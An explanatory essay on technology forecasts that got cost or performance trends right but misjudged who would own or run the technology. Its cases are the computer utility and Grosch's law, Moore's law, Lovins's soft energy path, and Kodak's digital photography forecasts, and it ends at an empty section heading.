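# Technology forecasts that got the trend right and the scenario wrong

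## Trend claims, scenario claims and the step between them

Technology forecasting means estimating how a technology will develop and what people will then do with it. Published forecasts often combine the two estimates without distinguishing them, as in this invented example: "A home battery that costs $8,000 today will cost $1,000 in ten years. Most households will therefore own one, and power companies will shrink to selling emergency supply." Since the 1960s, some forecasters have made predictions like this and been about right on price or performance but wrong about who would buy, own or run the product.

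The battery forecast contains three claims. The $1,000 price is a *trend claim*, a forecast of a measured quantity at a date, such as cost per unit, performance or total use. Household ownership and the shrunken power companies make up a *scenario claim*, a forecast of which products, users, firms, laws or institutions will exist. A *linking claim* connects the two. It is a forecast that a given level of the measured quantity will bring about a given use or arrangement, in this case that a price of $1,000 is enough to make most households buy. The linking claim is easy to miss because only the word "therefore" expresses it.

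### Extending a curve

The simplest way to make a trend claim is exponential extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity changes by the same percentage every year. If a cost starts at C0 and halves every h years, then after t years it is C0·2^(−t/h). Over 20 years, a cost that halves every 2 years falls 1,024-fold (ten halvings), while one that halves every 2.5 years falls 256-fold (eight halvings). The yearly declines are 29% and 24%, close enough that a few years of noisy data can hide the difference, but after 20 years one forecast is four times the other. The error seems smaller when measured in years, since the slower curve reaches the 1,024-fold drop after 25 years and a forecaster who picked the faster rate is therefore five years early.

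The experience curve relates unit cost to cumulative production instead of time. Its formula is C = C0·x^(−b), where C is unit cost, C0 is the starting unit cost, x is cumulative production as a multiple of its starting level, and b measures how strongly cost responds. Each doubling of x cuts unit cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. The pattern is also called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936.

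According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, a solar panel cost $106.09 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.377 in 2019, when it had installed 578,553 megawatts. Capacity therefore doubled 20.9 times while the price fell 281-fold. Solving for b gives 0.39, a learning rate of about 24%. (The page derives 19.3% from the same figures because of an arithmetic error.) Our World in Data quotes 20% for solar, an average over many studies. The difference compounds over 20.9 doublings, so a 20% rate would have left the 2019 price at about $1.00 per watt instead of $0.38.

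Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested exponential extrapolation on 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, did the same for the experience curve on 51 products. The two methods had similar errors, with the experience curve slightly more accurate. The errors were similar because cumulative production has usually grown exponentially too, and when it does, the two formulas describe the same line. For solar, cost fell about 11% a year while cumulative production grew about 37% a year, which together imply a b of 0.38.

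The hindcasts also produced a usable estimate of how wrong a forecast is likely to be. In the basic exponential model, the expected squared error on a logarithmic scale is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the usual year-to-year scatter, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The τ term comes from new noise and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated rate, which is the larger of the two when the forecast covers more years than the data. With five yearly changes in the data, the typical error at 20 years is a little over three times the error at five.

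That is a respectable record for trend claims, but it has limits. Lafond and colleagues gave the experience curve the true later production figures, which no real forecaster has. They also drew their data largely from published experience curves, so the sample leans towards products that had one. Our World in Data points out that bicycles, fridges and coal plants do not follow Wright's law. The cost of nuclear reactors has risen worldwide with experience. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) add in *The structure of technological learning* that the forecaster has to decide what counts as experience. They study machines that make hydrogen from water, and find that cost paths differ widely depending on whether Chinese and Western factories, or two rival designs, learn from each other's output.

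In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) still rate exponential extrapolation and the experience curve as the two best statistical methods for forecasting average global costs. But they find different trends when they split those costs into parts. The costs of solar panels and of installing them have both fallen about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbine costs have fallen 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off near $35 per megawatt-hour. They also note that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Growth must slow before then, and once it slows, the two methods give different forecasts. Extrapolation puts solar power at $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while the experience curve puts it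 at $12 to $15.

### One cost level, several configurations

Suppose the battery forecaster has the price right. A household could buy the $1,000 battery, or a power company could buy it, install it on the same garage wall and decide when it discharges. A landlord could run one large battery for a whole street, or people could use their car batteries instead of a wall unit. These are different *configurations*. A configuration is the form a technology takes in use, meaning which device is used and who owns it, pays for it and controls it. Cheaper cells make all of these configurations cheaper, so the fall in price does not determine which one wins. That depends on what is still expensive or difficult, such as credit, installation, or permission to sell power back to the grid.

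The best-known trend claim in computing was compatible with two scenarios. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, wrote that such chips would lead to "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer". He did not say whether families would own their computers or pay for time on someone else's.

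Solar panels trade on an essentially global market, with exceptions such as Japan, but countries installed them in different configurations in 2025. Pakistan installed close to 16 gigawatts (GW), almost all of it in small distributed systems. Much of India's 56 GW came from utility-scale plants that developers hurried to build ahead of rules on domestic content. Both figures come from IEA-PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), the annual count by a research programme under the International Energy Agency (IEA). Saudi Arabia added nearly 7 GW through large state procurement programmes and independent power producers, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

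A forecaster who used the full cost of solar electricity in each country, rather than the panel price, might have foreseen some of these differences. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the full cost varies about tenfold between countries, with roughly half of the variation due to how much electricity a panel yields there and a quarter due to the cost of finance. But even the full cost would not have predicted much of what happened in Pakistan. PV Tech's *Pakistan added 27GW of distributed solar in 2023-25 as consumers move off-grid* attributes the boom to high power prices after the European energy crisis of 2022, shortages on the grid, and cheap panels that were easy to install. To work there, a linking claim would have needed to include at least the price and reliability of the alternative. Adding such conditions makes the claim easier to test, but it then applies to fewer cases.

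### The arithmetic of detailed stories

Details make a scenario more persuasive but less likely to be entirely right. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, on average eight will come true, but the chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Even if the forecaster judged every probability correctly, the scenario will usually get most details right but be false as a whole about nine times in ten. Raising the chance of each detail to 90% raises the joint chance to only about 35%.

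Events in a coherent story are usually not independent. If cheap batteries lead households to buy them, and mass buying leads power companies to change their tariffs, each event makes the next much more likely. The chance of the whole story is the chance of the first event multiplied by the chance of each later event *given* everything before it. If the first event has an 80% chance and each of the next nine has a 95% chance given the events before it, the whole story has a chance of about 50%. Ten details with an 80% chance each can have a joint chance of at most 80%, and only if they all happen or all fail together. The joint chance can also be as low as zero, because each detail fails in 20% of possible futures, and five that fail in different futures would together rule out every future.

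People who know this arithmetic can also misuse it to make an event look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, used the case in 2016 to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters who multiply stages often fail to ask how likely the fifth stage is if the first four have already happened against expectations. They may also overlook other routes to the same result, and if they give every stage a middling probability, they can push the total towards zero by listing more stages. Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether, which seems too strong. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that his probabilities were already conditional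 and that he had seen no likely alternative route. The objection applies to careless multiplication, and it applies less to a fully specified scenario, where all the details have to come true by definition, than to a single outcome that several paths could reach.

Readers mostly judge a detailed story more likely than a bare one. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension.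 Students made the same error with natural disasters, giving a 2.2% chance to a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and a 3.1% chance to a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

Their explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. The invasion makes the diplomatic break easy to believe, and that high conditional estimate raises the estimate for the whole story. In the same way, a reader who accepts the linking claim that $1,000 batteries would sell may conclude that a world full of household batteries is probable without asking how probable the $1,000 price is.

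Psychologists still disagree about how fundamental the error is. Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer held that it can disappear when people are asked for frequencies instead of probabilities. That would suggest a remedy, which is to ask in how many of 100 possible futures the whole scenario happens, though a scenario still can't be more probable than any of its parts. The Istanbul result also fits the way people ordinarily read scenarios, because each group saw only one version.

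### Four outcomes and the grader's choices

The battery forecast has four possible outcomes, because its trend claim and its scenario claim can each turn out right or wrong.

| | Scenario right | Scenario wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trend right** | Batteries cost $1,000 and most households own one. The linking claim fits the facts, though something other than price may have driven the sales. | Batteries cost $1,000 and power companies own them. The linking claim failed. |
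| **Trend wrong** | Batteries still cost $4,000, but blackouts have led most households to buy one. The price threshold in the linking claim was unnecessary. | Batteries still cost $4,000 and few households own one. The linking claim remains untested. |

A trend claim can also be wrong because the cost fell further than forecast. If batteries cost $300 and few households buy them, the linking claim has been tested and found wrong, although the other two claims were also wrong.

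Grading is less mechanical than the table suggests, because much depends on when the grader looks. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of Moore's forecast, the industry had met his projection by 1975, and in that year he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years. A grader in 1975 would have marked yearly doubling correct, but a grader in 1995 would not. At that rate, a chip in 1995 would have held 68 billion components, while an Intel Pentium of that time held nearly 5 million transistors. Grades for scenario claims also change with the date, usually in the forecaster's favour, because an arrangement missing in the target year may still appear five years later. Moore gave no date for his home computers, and his "or at least" covered the main alternative, so it is hard to name a year in which that prediction could have been marked wrong.

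Even a plain numerical forecast can be right or wrong depending on whose count is used, and no scoring formula can fix that if the forecast doesn't name its source. A forecast that the world would add more than 650 GW of solar capacity in 2025 would be wrong by the IEA's count of 605 GW, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), but right by IEA-PVPS's count of 698 GW. Some of the gap arises because statisticians differ on which figure to record for a solar farm that has, for example, 150 MW of panels but equipment that can deliver only 100 MW to the grid. At the current size of the market, such differences in method can amount to several tens of gigawatts, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026).

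A forecast's numbers can be harder to grade than its scenario. The IEA puts Pakistan's new solar capacity in 2025 at about 10 GW and IEA-PVPS puts it at close to 16 GW, but both describe it as almost entirely distributed. A forecast that Pakistan's solar boom would consist of small systems, with few large plants, would therefore get the same grade whichever source was used.

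## Cheaper computing and the central computer utility, 1964–1981

Many computer researchers of the 1960s expected people to buy computing from large central machines, much as they bought electricity from a power company. They called such a supplier a computer utility. The idea was in print by April 1959, when a Berkeley Enterprises magazine published Alan O. Mann's article "Computer Power: A Public Utility?" John McCarthy, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), discussed it in a lecture there in the spring of 1961. Fano writes in *The MAC System* (1964) that McCarthy proposed a "community utility" that would supply computer power to each customer "where, when, and in the amount needed".

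A utility of this kind needed *time-sharing*, in which one computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. MIT had been running such a system for part of its staff since November 1963. Robert Fano printed the record of one of his sessions on it, from the morning of 9 June 1964. In 63 minutes he wrote, corrected and ran a program that finds prime numbers, using 1.3 minutes of computer time. If he had been the only user, the computer would have been idle for about 98% of the session. Up to 24 people could use it at once, which spread its cost over far more work.

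### Greenberger's information utility

McCarthy's lecture and the others in the series were published as a book in 1962, according to the blog post *Fifty years of seconds* (2011). Martin Greenberger, who taught at MIT's school of management, edited the book. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) presented the forecast to readers of *The Atlantic*, comparing computing with electricity point by point. He wrote that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or pay for about 30,000 additions or other simple operations. Electricity rates had been stable for over twenty years, while the cost of computing was falling steadily.

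He didn't predict how far costs would fall. *Third-Generation Computer Trends*, a RAND paper, projected that computers in 1975 would be 200 times faster, 1,000 times smaller and 500 times cheaper. Costs kept falling, by more than almost anyone expected. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) estimated that the cost of a transistor had dropped about ten-million-fold since 1960, equivalent to halving every 18 months for 35 years.

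Greenberger's scenario claims were much more detailed. Computing can't be stored, so a supplier would need enough capacity for peak demand. It would also have to pay for very large supervisory programs. He thought these costs might justify a regulated monopoly. If the industry stayed private, "one or two firms of giant proportions" would probably dominate it. Shops would check a customer's credit instantly through a terminal, and "money keys" would nearly eliminate cash. A central computer would run the stock exchange without floor specialists, and perhaps without brokers. Families would shop from catalogues at home, and the utility would sell data on what they bought. "Barring unforeseen obstacles", he wrote, the service "may be as commonplace by 2000 AD as telephone service is today".

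Most of those uses arrived. Card payments, home shopping, largely electronic stock exchanges and a trade in consumer data are ordinary now, though cash survives and small investors still go through brokers. Other writers of the period predicted uses about as well. In 1971 Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, listed home information services that included films from a video library, a newspaper arranged to the reader's preferences, and a restaurant search that showed menus and took reservations. Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) reprints part of the list. In 1970 McCarthy described a home terminal that would give access to books, newspapers and airline schedules through a time-shared computer. Thirty years later, McCarthy claimed "quite a few prophet points" for the paper.

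The configuration turned out differently. In 2000, people who shopped or read the news online mostly used a computer they had bought and software they had installed on it. Greenberger had compared several forms of utility, including one in which large companies ran their own, but he left out the possibility that small users would own small computers.

### Grosch's law

The assumption that large machines were the economical ones had a rule behind it. Herbert Grosch, an early computing specialist, plotted it on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, as he recalled in *Grosch's Law Revisited*, and published it in 1953. In its usual form, power rises with the square of price:

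P = k·S²

Here P is the computing power of a system, S is its price, and k depends on the state of technology. The cost of one operation is proportional to S/P, which equals 1/(k·S). Doubling the spending therefore buys four times the power and halves the cost of each operation. Cutting that cost to a tenth requires spending ten times as much, on a machine a hundred times as powerful.

If four firms each needed a $1 million computer, Grosch's law implied that one $2 million machine could do all their work, so they could share it for $500,000 each. Forty firms sharing a larger machine would each save more. This was a reason to build the largest machine possible, and time-sharing let many customers keep it busy.

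The formula also separates the fall in computing costs over time, which is a rise in k, from the advantage of large machines, which comes from the exponent of 2. If the exponent dropped to 1, an operation would cost 1/k on a machine of any size, and k could keep rising as before. Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) also treats the two as unrelated. A forecaster could therefore be right about falling costs for decades and still have no reason to expect large central machines.

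The evidence for the exponent was decent but untidy. Grosch's data points ran from hand calculation with log tables to early electronic computers such as ENIAC, so his line mixed the effect of size with the effect of better technology. Kenneth Knight later compared machines launched in the same year, which removes most of that problem. He found exponents of about 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work, so doubling the budget bought roughly six to nine times the power. Shape of Code refitted Knight's data for 1953–1961 and got a value close to Grosch's when it fitted all the years in a single model, but not when it fitted each year separately. Large machines do seem to have been better value, but how much better is uncertain.

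### The case for sharing, and its weak point

By the late 1960s the computer utility had become a public policy question. In November 1966 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry into computers that customers reached over telephone lines. In *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, a report based on his MIT doctoral thesis, Selwyn (1970) asked whether computing was a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several competitors.

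Selwyn began with running costs, since a large computer needs more staff, space and supplies. In data on 1,039 federal government installations, he found that these costs rose more slowly than hardware rent. By his fitted equation, an installation that paid twice the rent had only about 1.7 times the total expenses. Under Grosch's law, twice the rent buys four times the computing power, so the full cost per operation falls by 57%, compared with 50% for rent alone.

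He then tested whether buyers behaved as though this were true. He used the survivor method, which assumes that the sizes firms choose in practice are the efficient ones. He applied it to nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing firms and concluded that firms did act as if large machines were cheaper to use. The most efficient size might even have been larger than any computer then on sale. He therefore argued that public policy should encourage firms to share computers.

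Yet the great majority of installed computers were small, and Selwyn's explanation for this has held up better than his recommendation. Firms liked the prestige of having their own machine, worried about the security of their data, and wanted the computer free whenever they needed it. A computer was also a small part of a company's total expenses, so many managers saw little point in saving money by sharing one with other firms, which might be competitors.

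That last consideration matters more as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a customer could pay $1,000 a year for a small machine, or $500 for the same work on a large shared one plus $300 for the telephone line and the overhead of sharing. The utility saves this customer $200. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the $300 stays the same, the small machine costs $100 and the utility costs $350, so the customer leaves. Grosch's law still holds in this example, but the trend that was supposed to bring about the computer utility has removed the reason for it.

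Baran, who himself expected computer utilities, wrote in *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967) that computation was getting cheaper so quickly that communication had become the overriding cost of sharing a machine. His *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (1968) put communication at more than half the system cost in some of the utilities then under consideration. He blamed a telephone network designed for voice calls, and FCC rules that stopped separate customers from pooling their traffic on one line. Better rules might have helped the utilities, but the simple analogy with electricity did not include that condition.

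### The end of the large machine's advantage

Businesses bought time-sharing for a while. General Electric and Control Data introduced services for firms too small to have their own computer, and Time magazine reported that such a system could link up to 500 customers to one large machine. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) describes time-sharing as a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolescent. IBM launched its Personal Computer in 1981.

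The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, had by then changed the comparison between large and small machines. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that the law still seemed to hold among computers of a similar class but failed between classes. A big mainframe could still be better value than a small mainframe without being better value than a desktop machine. The utility forecast depended on the comparison between classes. A 1986 reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, went further and concluded that the law no longer applied to minicomputers, the class between mainframes and desktop machines.

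Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, compared the price and performance of computer systems and found constant returns to scale: doubling the spending bought double the power (an exponent of 1). On this finding, cheaper hardware was no longer a reason for an organisation to centralise its computers. A reader objected in *ACM forum*, the same journal's letters pages, that Mendelson had started from a model with constant returns and then presented constant returns as a finding. According to Shape of Code, the public data for the years after Knight's study are too sparse for a reliable answer. The exact exponent in the 1980s is therefore open to dispute, but the outcome in the market is clearer, since microprocessor machines had displaced both mainframes and minicomputers as rival platforms by the early 1990s.

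Cost does not explain the whole change. Langlois (2021), in *Disintermediation*, emphasises entrepreneurship and decentralised learning in the rise of the personal computer and the internet. Fano expected customers of a computer utility to value shared programs, data and collaboration much more than raw computing power. These benefits did not depend on a central processor, and the internet later provided them to personal computer owners too.

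### Moore's projection and its modest scenario

Moore started from the same falling costs in 1965 but said far less about who would supply or own the machines. His trend claim was the bolder of the two, since he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975 by extending a line through only five data points, the latest for chips with a few dozen components. He later said he had not expected the projection to be very precise.

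The most complex chip on the market in 1975 was a 16,384-bit charge-coupled device memory. Moore counted 32,000 components in it, about two per bit. By that count, his projection was too high by a factor of two, or one year early. The usual verdict is that the industry met the projection. This one is stricter, but an error of that size is still a very good result for a projected thousandfold increase.

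A forecaster can check whether a trend will last by splitting it into its causes, as Moore did in his 1975 revision, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). On his yearly-doubling curve, growth since 1959 was about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640-fold together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space. The new memory chip had almost no wasted space left, so that source of growth was running out, and he therefore forecast the slower, two-year doubling.

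Moore put the slowdown at the end of the decade because he knew that Intel, which he had co-founded, was developing denser memories of the same type. They never went on sale as memories because stray particles from the packaging material corrupted the stored data, and growth slowed at once. In 1995, Moore judged that his calculation had been right and that he had spoiled it with "too much information".

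Moore's brief 1965 scenario included home computers or terminals, automatic controls for cars, portable communications equipment and an electronic wristwatch that lacked only a display. On the article's 40th anniversary, CBS News' *A Silicon Valley Prophet* (2005) reported that the computers, car controls and portable phones had all come about. Moore's trend and scenario both did well, though the scenario was undated and so easier to satisfy than Greenberger's. Moore also wrote that the biggest potential lay in large systems, such as telephone switching and data processing, so a reader in 1965 could have accepted the whole article and still invested in a computer utility.

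Moore did not act on his own remark about home computers, and in an interview with Engineer Live (2005) he said he had forgotten it. When he was running Intel, an engineer proposed a small home computer to him, but the only use anyone could suggest was storing recipes in the kitchen. Moore had forecast the cheap components and named the product, but he had no explanation of why a household would want one.

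### Cloud computing after 2006

Amazon began renting out storage and processing over the internet in 2006, charging customers by usage. Microsoft and Google built similar businesses, and the three companies now dominate the market, close to the "one or two firms" that Greenberger expected. They are private companies, and none is the regulated monopoly he had considered. Much of what people do on a phone or laptop now depends on these central machines, including storing photographs, searching and using AI models.

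Grosch's law does not hold for today's data centres. They contain thousands of processors, and doubling the spending does not quadruple the computing power. According to Shape of Code, large systems now save money through bulk discounts and by spreading fixed costs over many machines. The communication costs that worried Baran have also fallen enormously. Central computing is economical again, mostly for different reasons than in the 1960s. People's own devices also do some of the work, and an ordinary phone is far more powerful than the machine Fano shared with 23 other people.

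Some of Greenberger's reasoning only needed time. He expected better machines to reduce the overhead of time-sharing and simpler terminals to bring in ordinary users, and both happened. But he set his forecast for 2000, when the typical user owned the computer and its software, so he was wrong about the supplier. Without that date, the forecast looks early now, but it would have looked correct in 1975, when time-sharing was a substantial business, and mistaken in 1990, when the personal computer had replaced it.

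## Energy, photography and television, 1976–2000

In October 1976, the physicist Amory Lovins outlined the future of American energy in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He was 28 and represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain. His total for US energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, but the energy came from very different sources than he had outlined.

### Lovins's total for 2000

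In 1976 the United States used about 75 quads of primary energy a year. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or 1.055 exajoules (EJ). Primary energy is the energy in fuels and other sources before losses in power stations and refineries. Most official projections for 2000 ran from 130 to 170 quads. Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, sketched a path that reached about 95. The difference looks modest when expressed as yearly growth, which was 1% for his path and 2.3% to 3.5% for the official projections.

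Official forecasters mostly assumed that US energy use would keep rising in step with economic output, as it had for decades. Lovins started from what people wanted energy for, such as warm rooms, light and transport, and asked how little fuel could provide it. He collected what he called technical fixes, which gave the same service with less energy, used existing technology and already paid for themselves. They included insulation, heat pumps, better car engines, and factories that generated electricity from steam they were already producing. West Germany got about 29% of its electricity from such factories, compared with about 4% in the United States. He estimated that saving the equivalent of a barrel of oil a day generally cost under $8,000 in investment, while delivering the same amount of energy as new nuclear electricity cost $200,000 to $300,000. He concluded that the United States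 could double its energy efficiency by 2000 or shortly afterwards.

*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares long-range energy forecasts with the recorded total for 2000, which it gives as 103 EJ (105 EJ in one caption). The table below combines its figures with the ranges Lovins quoted in 1976, converted to exajoules.

| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | Total (EJ) | Error against 103 EJ |
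|---|---|---|
| Last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | +95% |
| Revised official forecast, 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Most official projections, as of 1976 | 137–179 | +33% to +74% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | +63% |
| Institute for Energy Analysis, June 1976 | 107–133 | +3% to +29% |
| Lovins, October 1976 | 100 | −3% |

The economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson used a statistical model of the economy. They assumed oil at roughly $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both prices turned out about right, but their forecast of total energy use was far too high. One explanation is that such models estimated people's response to prices from past data and could not represent new technology developed because energy had become expensive.

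The Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, came almost as close as Lovins, because it considered the lower end of its range more likely. Its director, Alvin Weinberg, was a prominent advocate of nuclear power, and the institute assumed a far more modest conservation programme than Lovins wanted. A forecaster in 1976 could therefore get the total about right without accepting anything Lovins wrote about renewable energy.

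A forecast can also get the total right because its errors cancel. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future published an energy projection that was about right for 1980, but only because energy use grew faster than expected in the 1960s and more slowly after the oil embargo. Its middle projection for 2000 was 37% too high. Lovins has a better claim to have understood what drove energy use. In Trellis' *A trip down the soft energy path*, a retrospective he wrote forty years later, he calculated that the United States used 56% less primary energy per dollar of output in 2015 than in 1975. Part of that fall must come from changes in what Americans produced, since a dollar of services usually takes less energy than a dollar of steel. But Craig and colleagues also identify rising efficiency after the oil embargoes as what most forecasters missed.

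His forecast may look more accurate for 2000 than it would for other years. Craig and colleagues note that his curve showed energy use decreasing, while recorded use rose from 87 EJ in 1990 to 103 EJ in 2000. If his curve was already falling during the 1990s, it was above 100 EJ in 1990, at least 15% too high. In that case, the two lines would just have happened to cross around 2000.

### Where the energy came from

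Lovins called the official plan, with its large power stations and synthetic fuels, the "hard path". His "soft path" combined efficiency with "soft technologies", which were renewable, varied, fairly simple to understand, and matched in scale and quality to the job. His list began with solar heating for buildings, followed by fuel made from farm, forestry and city waste, and by wind machines. Householders and neighbourhoods would own much of the equipment. He thought solar cells might prove convenient but counted them among the "exotic" methods that the soft path did not need. He wrote that the two paths differed in the technical and political structure of the energy system, not in the amount of energy used, so by his own standard the accurate total was the less important part of the sketch.

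The renewable share appears only in his chart, and readers have taken different figures from it. Craig and colleagues put it at 26% in 2000, compared with a recorded 7%. Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian energy scientist, puts it at 33% in Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* (2014). Neither figure is certain. Craig and colleagues' shares for the whole energy supply add up to 75% for the sketch and 114% for the record, so each set contains at least one misprint. Still, the renewable share in the sketch was between 3.7 and 4.7 times the recorded share, a gap far too large for a misprint to explain.

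The gap is wider without the sources that were already well established in 1976. According to Smil, renewables supplied 9.4% of US energy in 2011. Most of that came from hydroelectric dams and burning wood, largely waste from the timber industry. Liquid biofuels, wind and solar together supplied 3.35%.

In 2000 the United States still ran mainly on the fuels of the hard path, though it used much less of them than planners had expected. Oil, gas and coal supplied about 85% of its energy, and nuclear reactors about a fifth of its electricity. It had about 100 reactors and hardly any electric cars, whereas the official projections of the mid-1970s had implied 450 to 800 reactors and some 15 million electric cars. The official forecasters were wrong about total energy use and much of the scenario, while Lovins was wrong mainly about supply.

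Smil objects mainly to the speed Lovins assumed. Coal took about 35 years to grow from 5% to 25% of the world's energy supply, oil about 40 and natural gas about 55. In Lovins's scenario, soft technologies grow from very little to a quarter or a third of US supply in 24 years. Smil concedes that three cases do not determine the pace of the next transition, and a single country can move faster than the world. But the histories of coal and oil were available in 1976 and suggested a date much later than 2000.

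Renewables began to grow quickly in about 2010, which Lovins describes as roughly 35 years late. Much of that growth came from wind farms and from the solar cells he had thought unnecessary, and little from the solar heating he had put first. Ownership also varies, since Pakistan's small solar systems fit his forecast fairly well, but India's utility-scale solar plants are central power stations.

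### A path to choose

The best defence of Lovins is that he recommended the soft path without predicting that the country would take it. He warned in a footnote that the proportions were "only indicative and illustrative", and he said the growth of soft technologies depended on "aggressive support". In his retrospective he calls the sketch "explicitly not a forecast". The science writer Alexis Madrigal also thought it was not quite a forecast, as quoted in RenewEconomy's check of Smil's list of failed renewable forecasts.

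That is a fair defence, but it applies to the total as well as to the renewable share. Lovins still claims credit for the total, calling it "foresight". It seems more consistent to treat the whole sketch as a forecast of what would happen with aggressive government support, and to grade it only if that support came. Whether it came is disputed. Lovins says that federal policy was largely hostile to renewables for 32 of the following 40 years, while Smil, writing about an overlapping period, describes more than 20 years of highly subsidised development. Lovins had not specified which laws or how much money would count as aggressive support, so there is no agreed way to decide whether to grade the forecast.

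He attached no such condition to some of his other claims, including that the two paths were mutually exclusive because each would absorb the money, skills and political will that the other needed. By 2000 US energy use was close to that of the soft path, but the fuels were roughly those of the hard path. Lovins maintains that events have confirmed his claim of exclusivity, citing the competition between the two kinds of technology for market share and political influence. But competition is a much weaker claim than exclusivity, which is hard to reconcile with the mixture that emerged.

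Specialists at the time judged Lovins's work largely according to their own side in the energy debate. Martin Greenberger, who had forecast the computer utility, was by then working on energy policy, and he and his colleagues asked close to 200 energy specialists to grade the decade's major studies. Craig and colleagues report that specialists who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E for quality, the lowest mark, while environmentally minded specialists gave him an A−. Both groups ranked him at or near the top for influence. President Carter invited him to the White House in 1977 to discuss the article, so Lovins may have helped bring about the lower energy use he described, though nobody can say by how much.

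### Kodak's forecasts of digital photography

Lovins could blame the federal government for the shortfall in renewable energy. Eastman Kodak's forecasters, by contrast, worked for a company that dominated the film market and could change its own products.

In 1975 Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, completed the first portable digital camera, which recorded about 10,000 pixels. By 1986 Kodak's laboratories had a camera with a million, a hundredfold increase in 11 years, or a doubling about every 20 months. Sasson's technical report on his prototype described a scenario in which people would have a small colour camera with removable memory and could send its pictures over ordinary communication lines. The head of the division said "Yes, and I hope you will fail" when Sasson's manager asked whether the work should continue.

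Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) tell that story in *Kodak’s Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal*, using interviews with 23 of the company's decision-makers and its reports, speeches and internal documents. They also found that as early as 1978 Kodak forecast that digital technology would replace film in the 2000s, as it did.

In August 1981 Sony announced the Mavica, an electronic camera that recorded still video images. According to Larish's *Electronic Imaging In Consumer Photography*, many people predicted the end of film, though years later consumers had still not adopted the product. One of Kodak's largest photofinishing retailers asked Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether it should worry. *How Kodak Failed* (2018), by a later colleague of Barabba's, describes the study that Barabba then carried out with the chief executive's support. Barabba looked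 at the cost of digital equipment, the quality of images and prints, and how well cameras, displays and printers worked together. He concluded that digital photography could replace film, but that it would pose little threat for some time and Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare.

His colleague calls this remarkably accurate, but that depends on what the ten years meant. The estimate was cautious if it meant that film would be safe for ten years, since worldwide sales of digital cameras first passed a million only in 1999. But if it meant that digital cameras would rival film by then, it was about a decade too early, and the 1978 forecast was better. Barabba had also named the million-pixel camera as a tipping point for digital photography. Kodak achieved that resolution in a laboratory in 1986, but not at a price families would pay, so there was no rush of customers.

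In the 1990s, Kodak's managers again overestimated how quickly people would adopt digital photography. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, later recalled that the company had expected the change to come fast and had needed an interim strategy when it did not. The error led to large losses in the digital division. On this evidence, Kodak recognized the change early, contrary to the popular story that it failed to see digital photography coming.

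### Photo CD, prints and the camera phone

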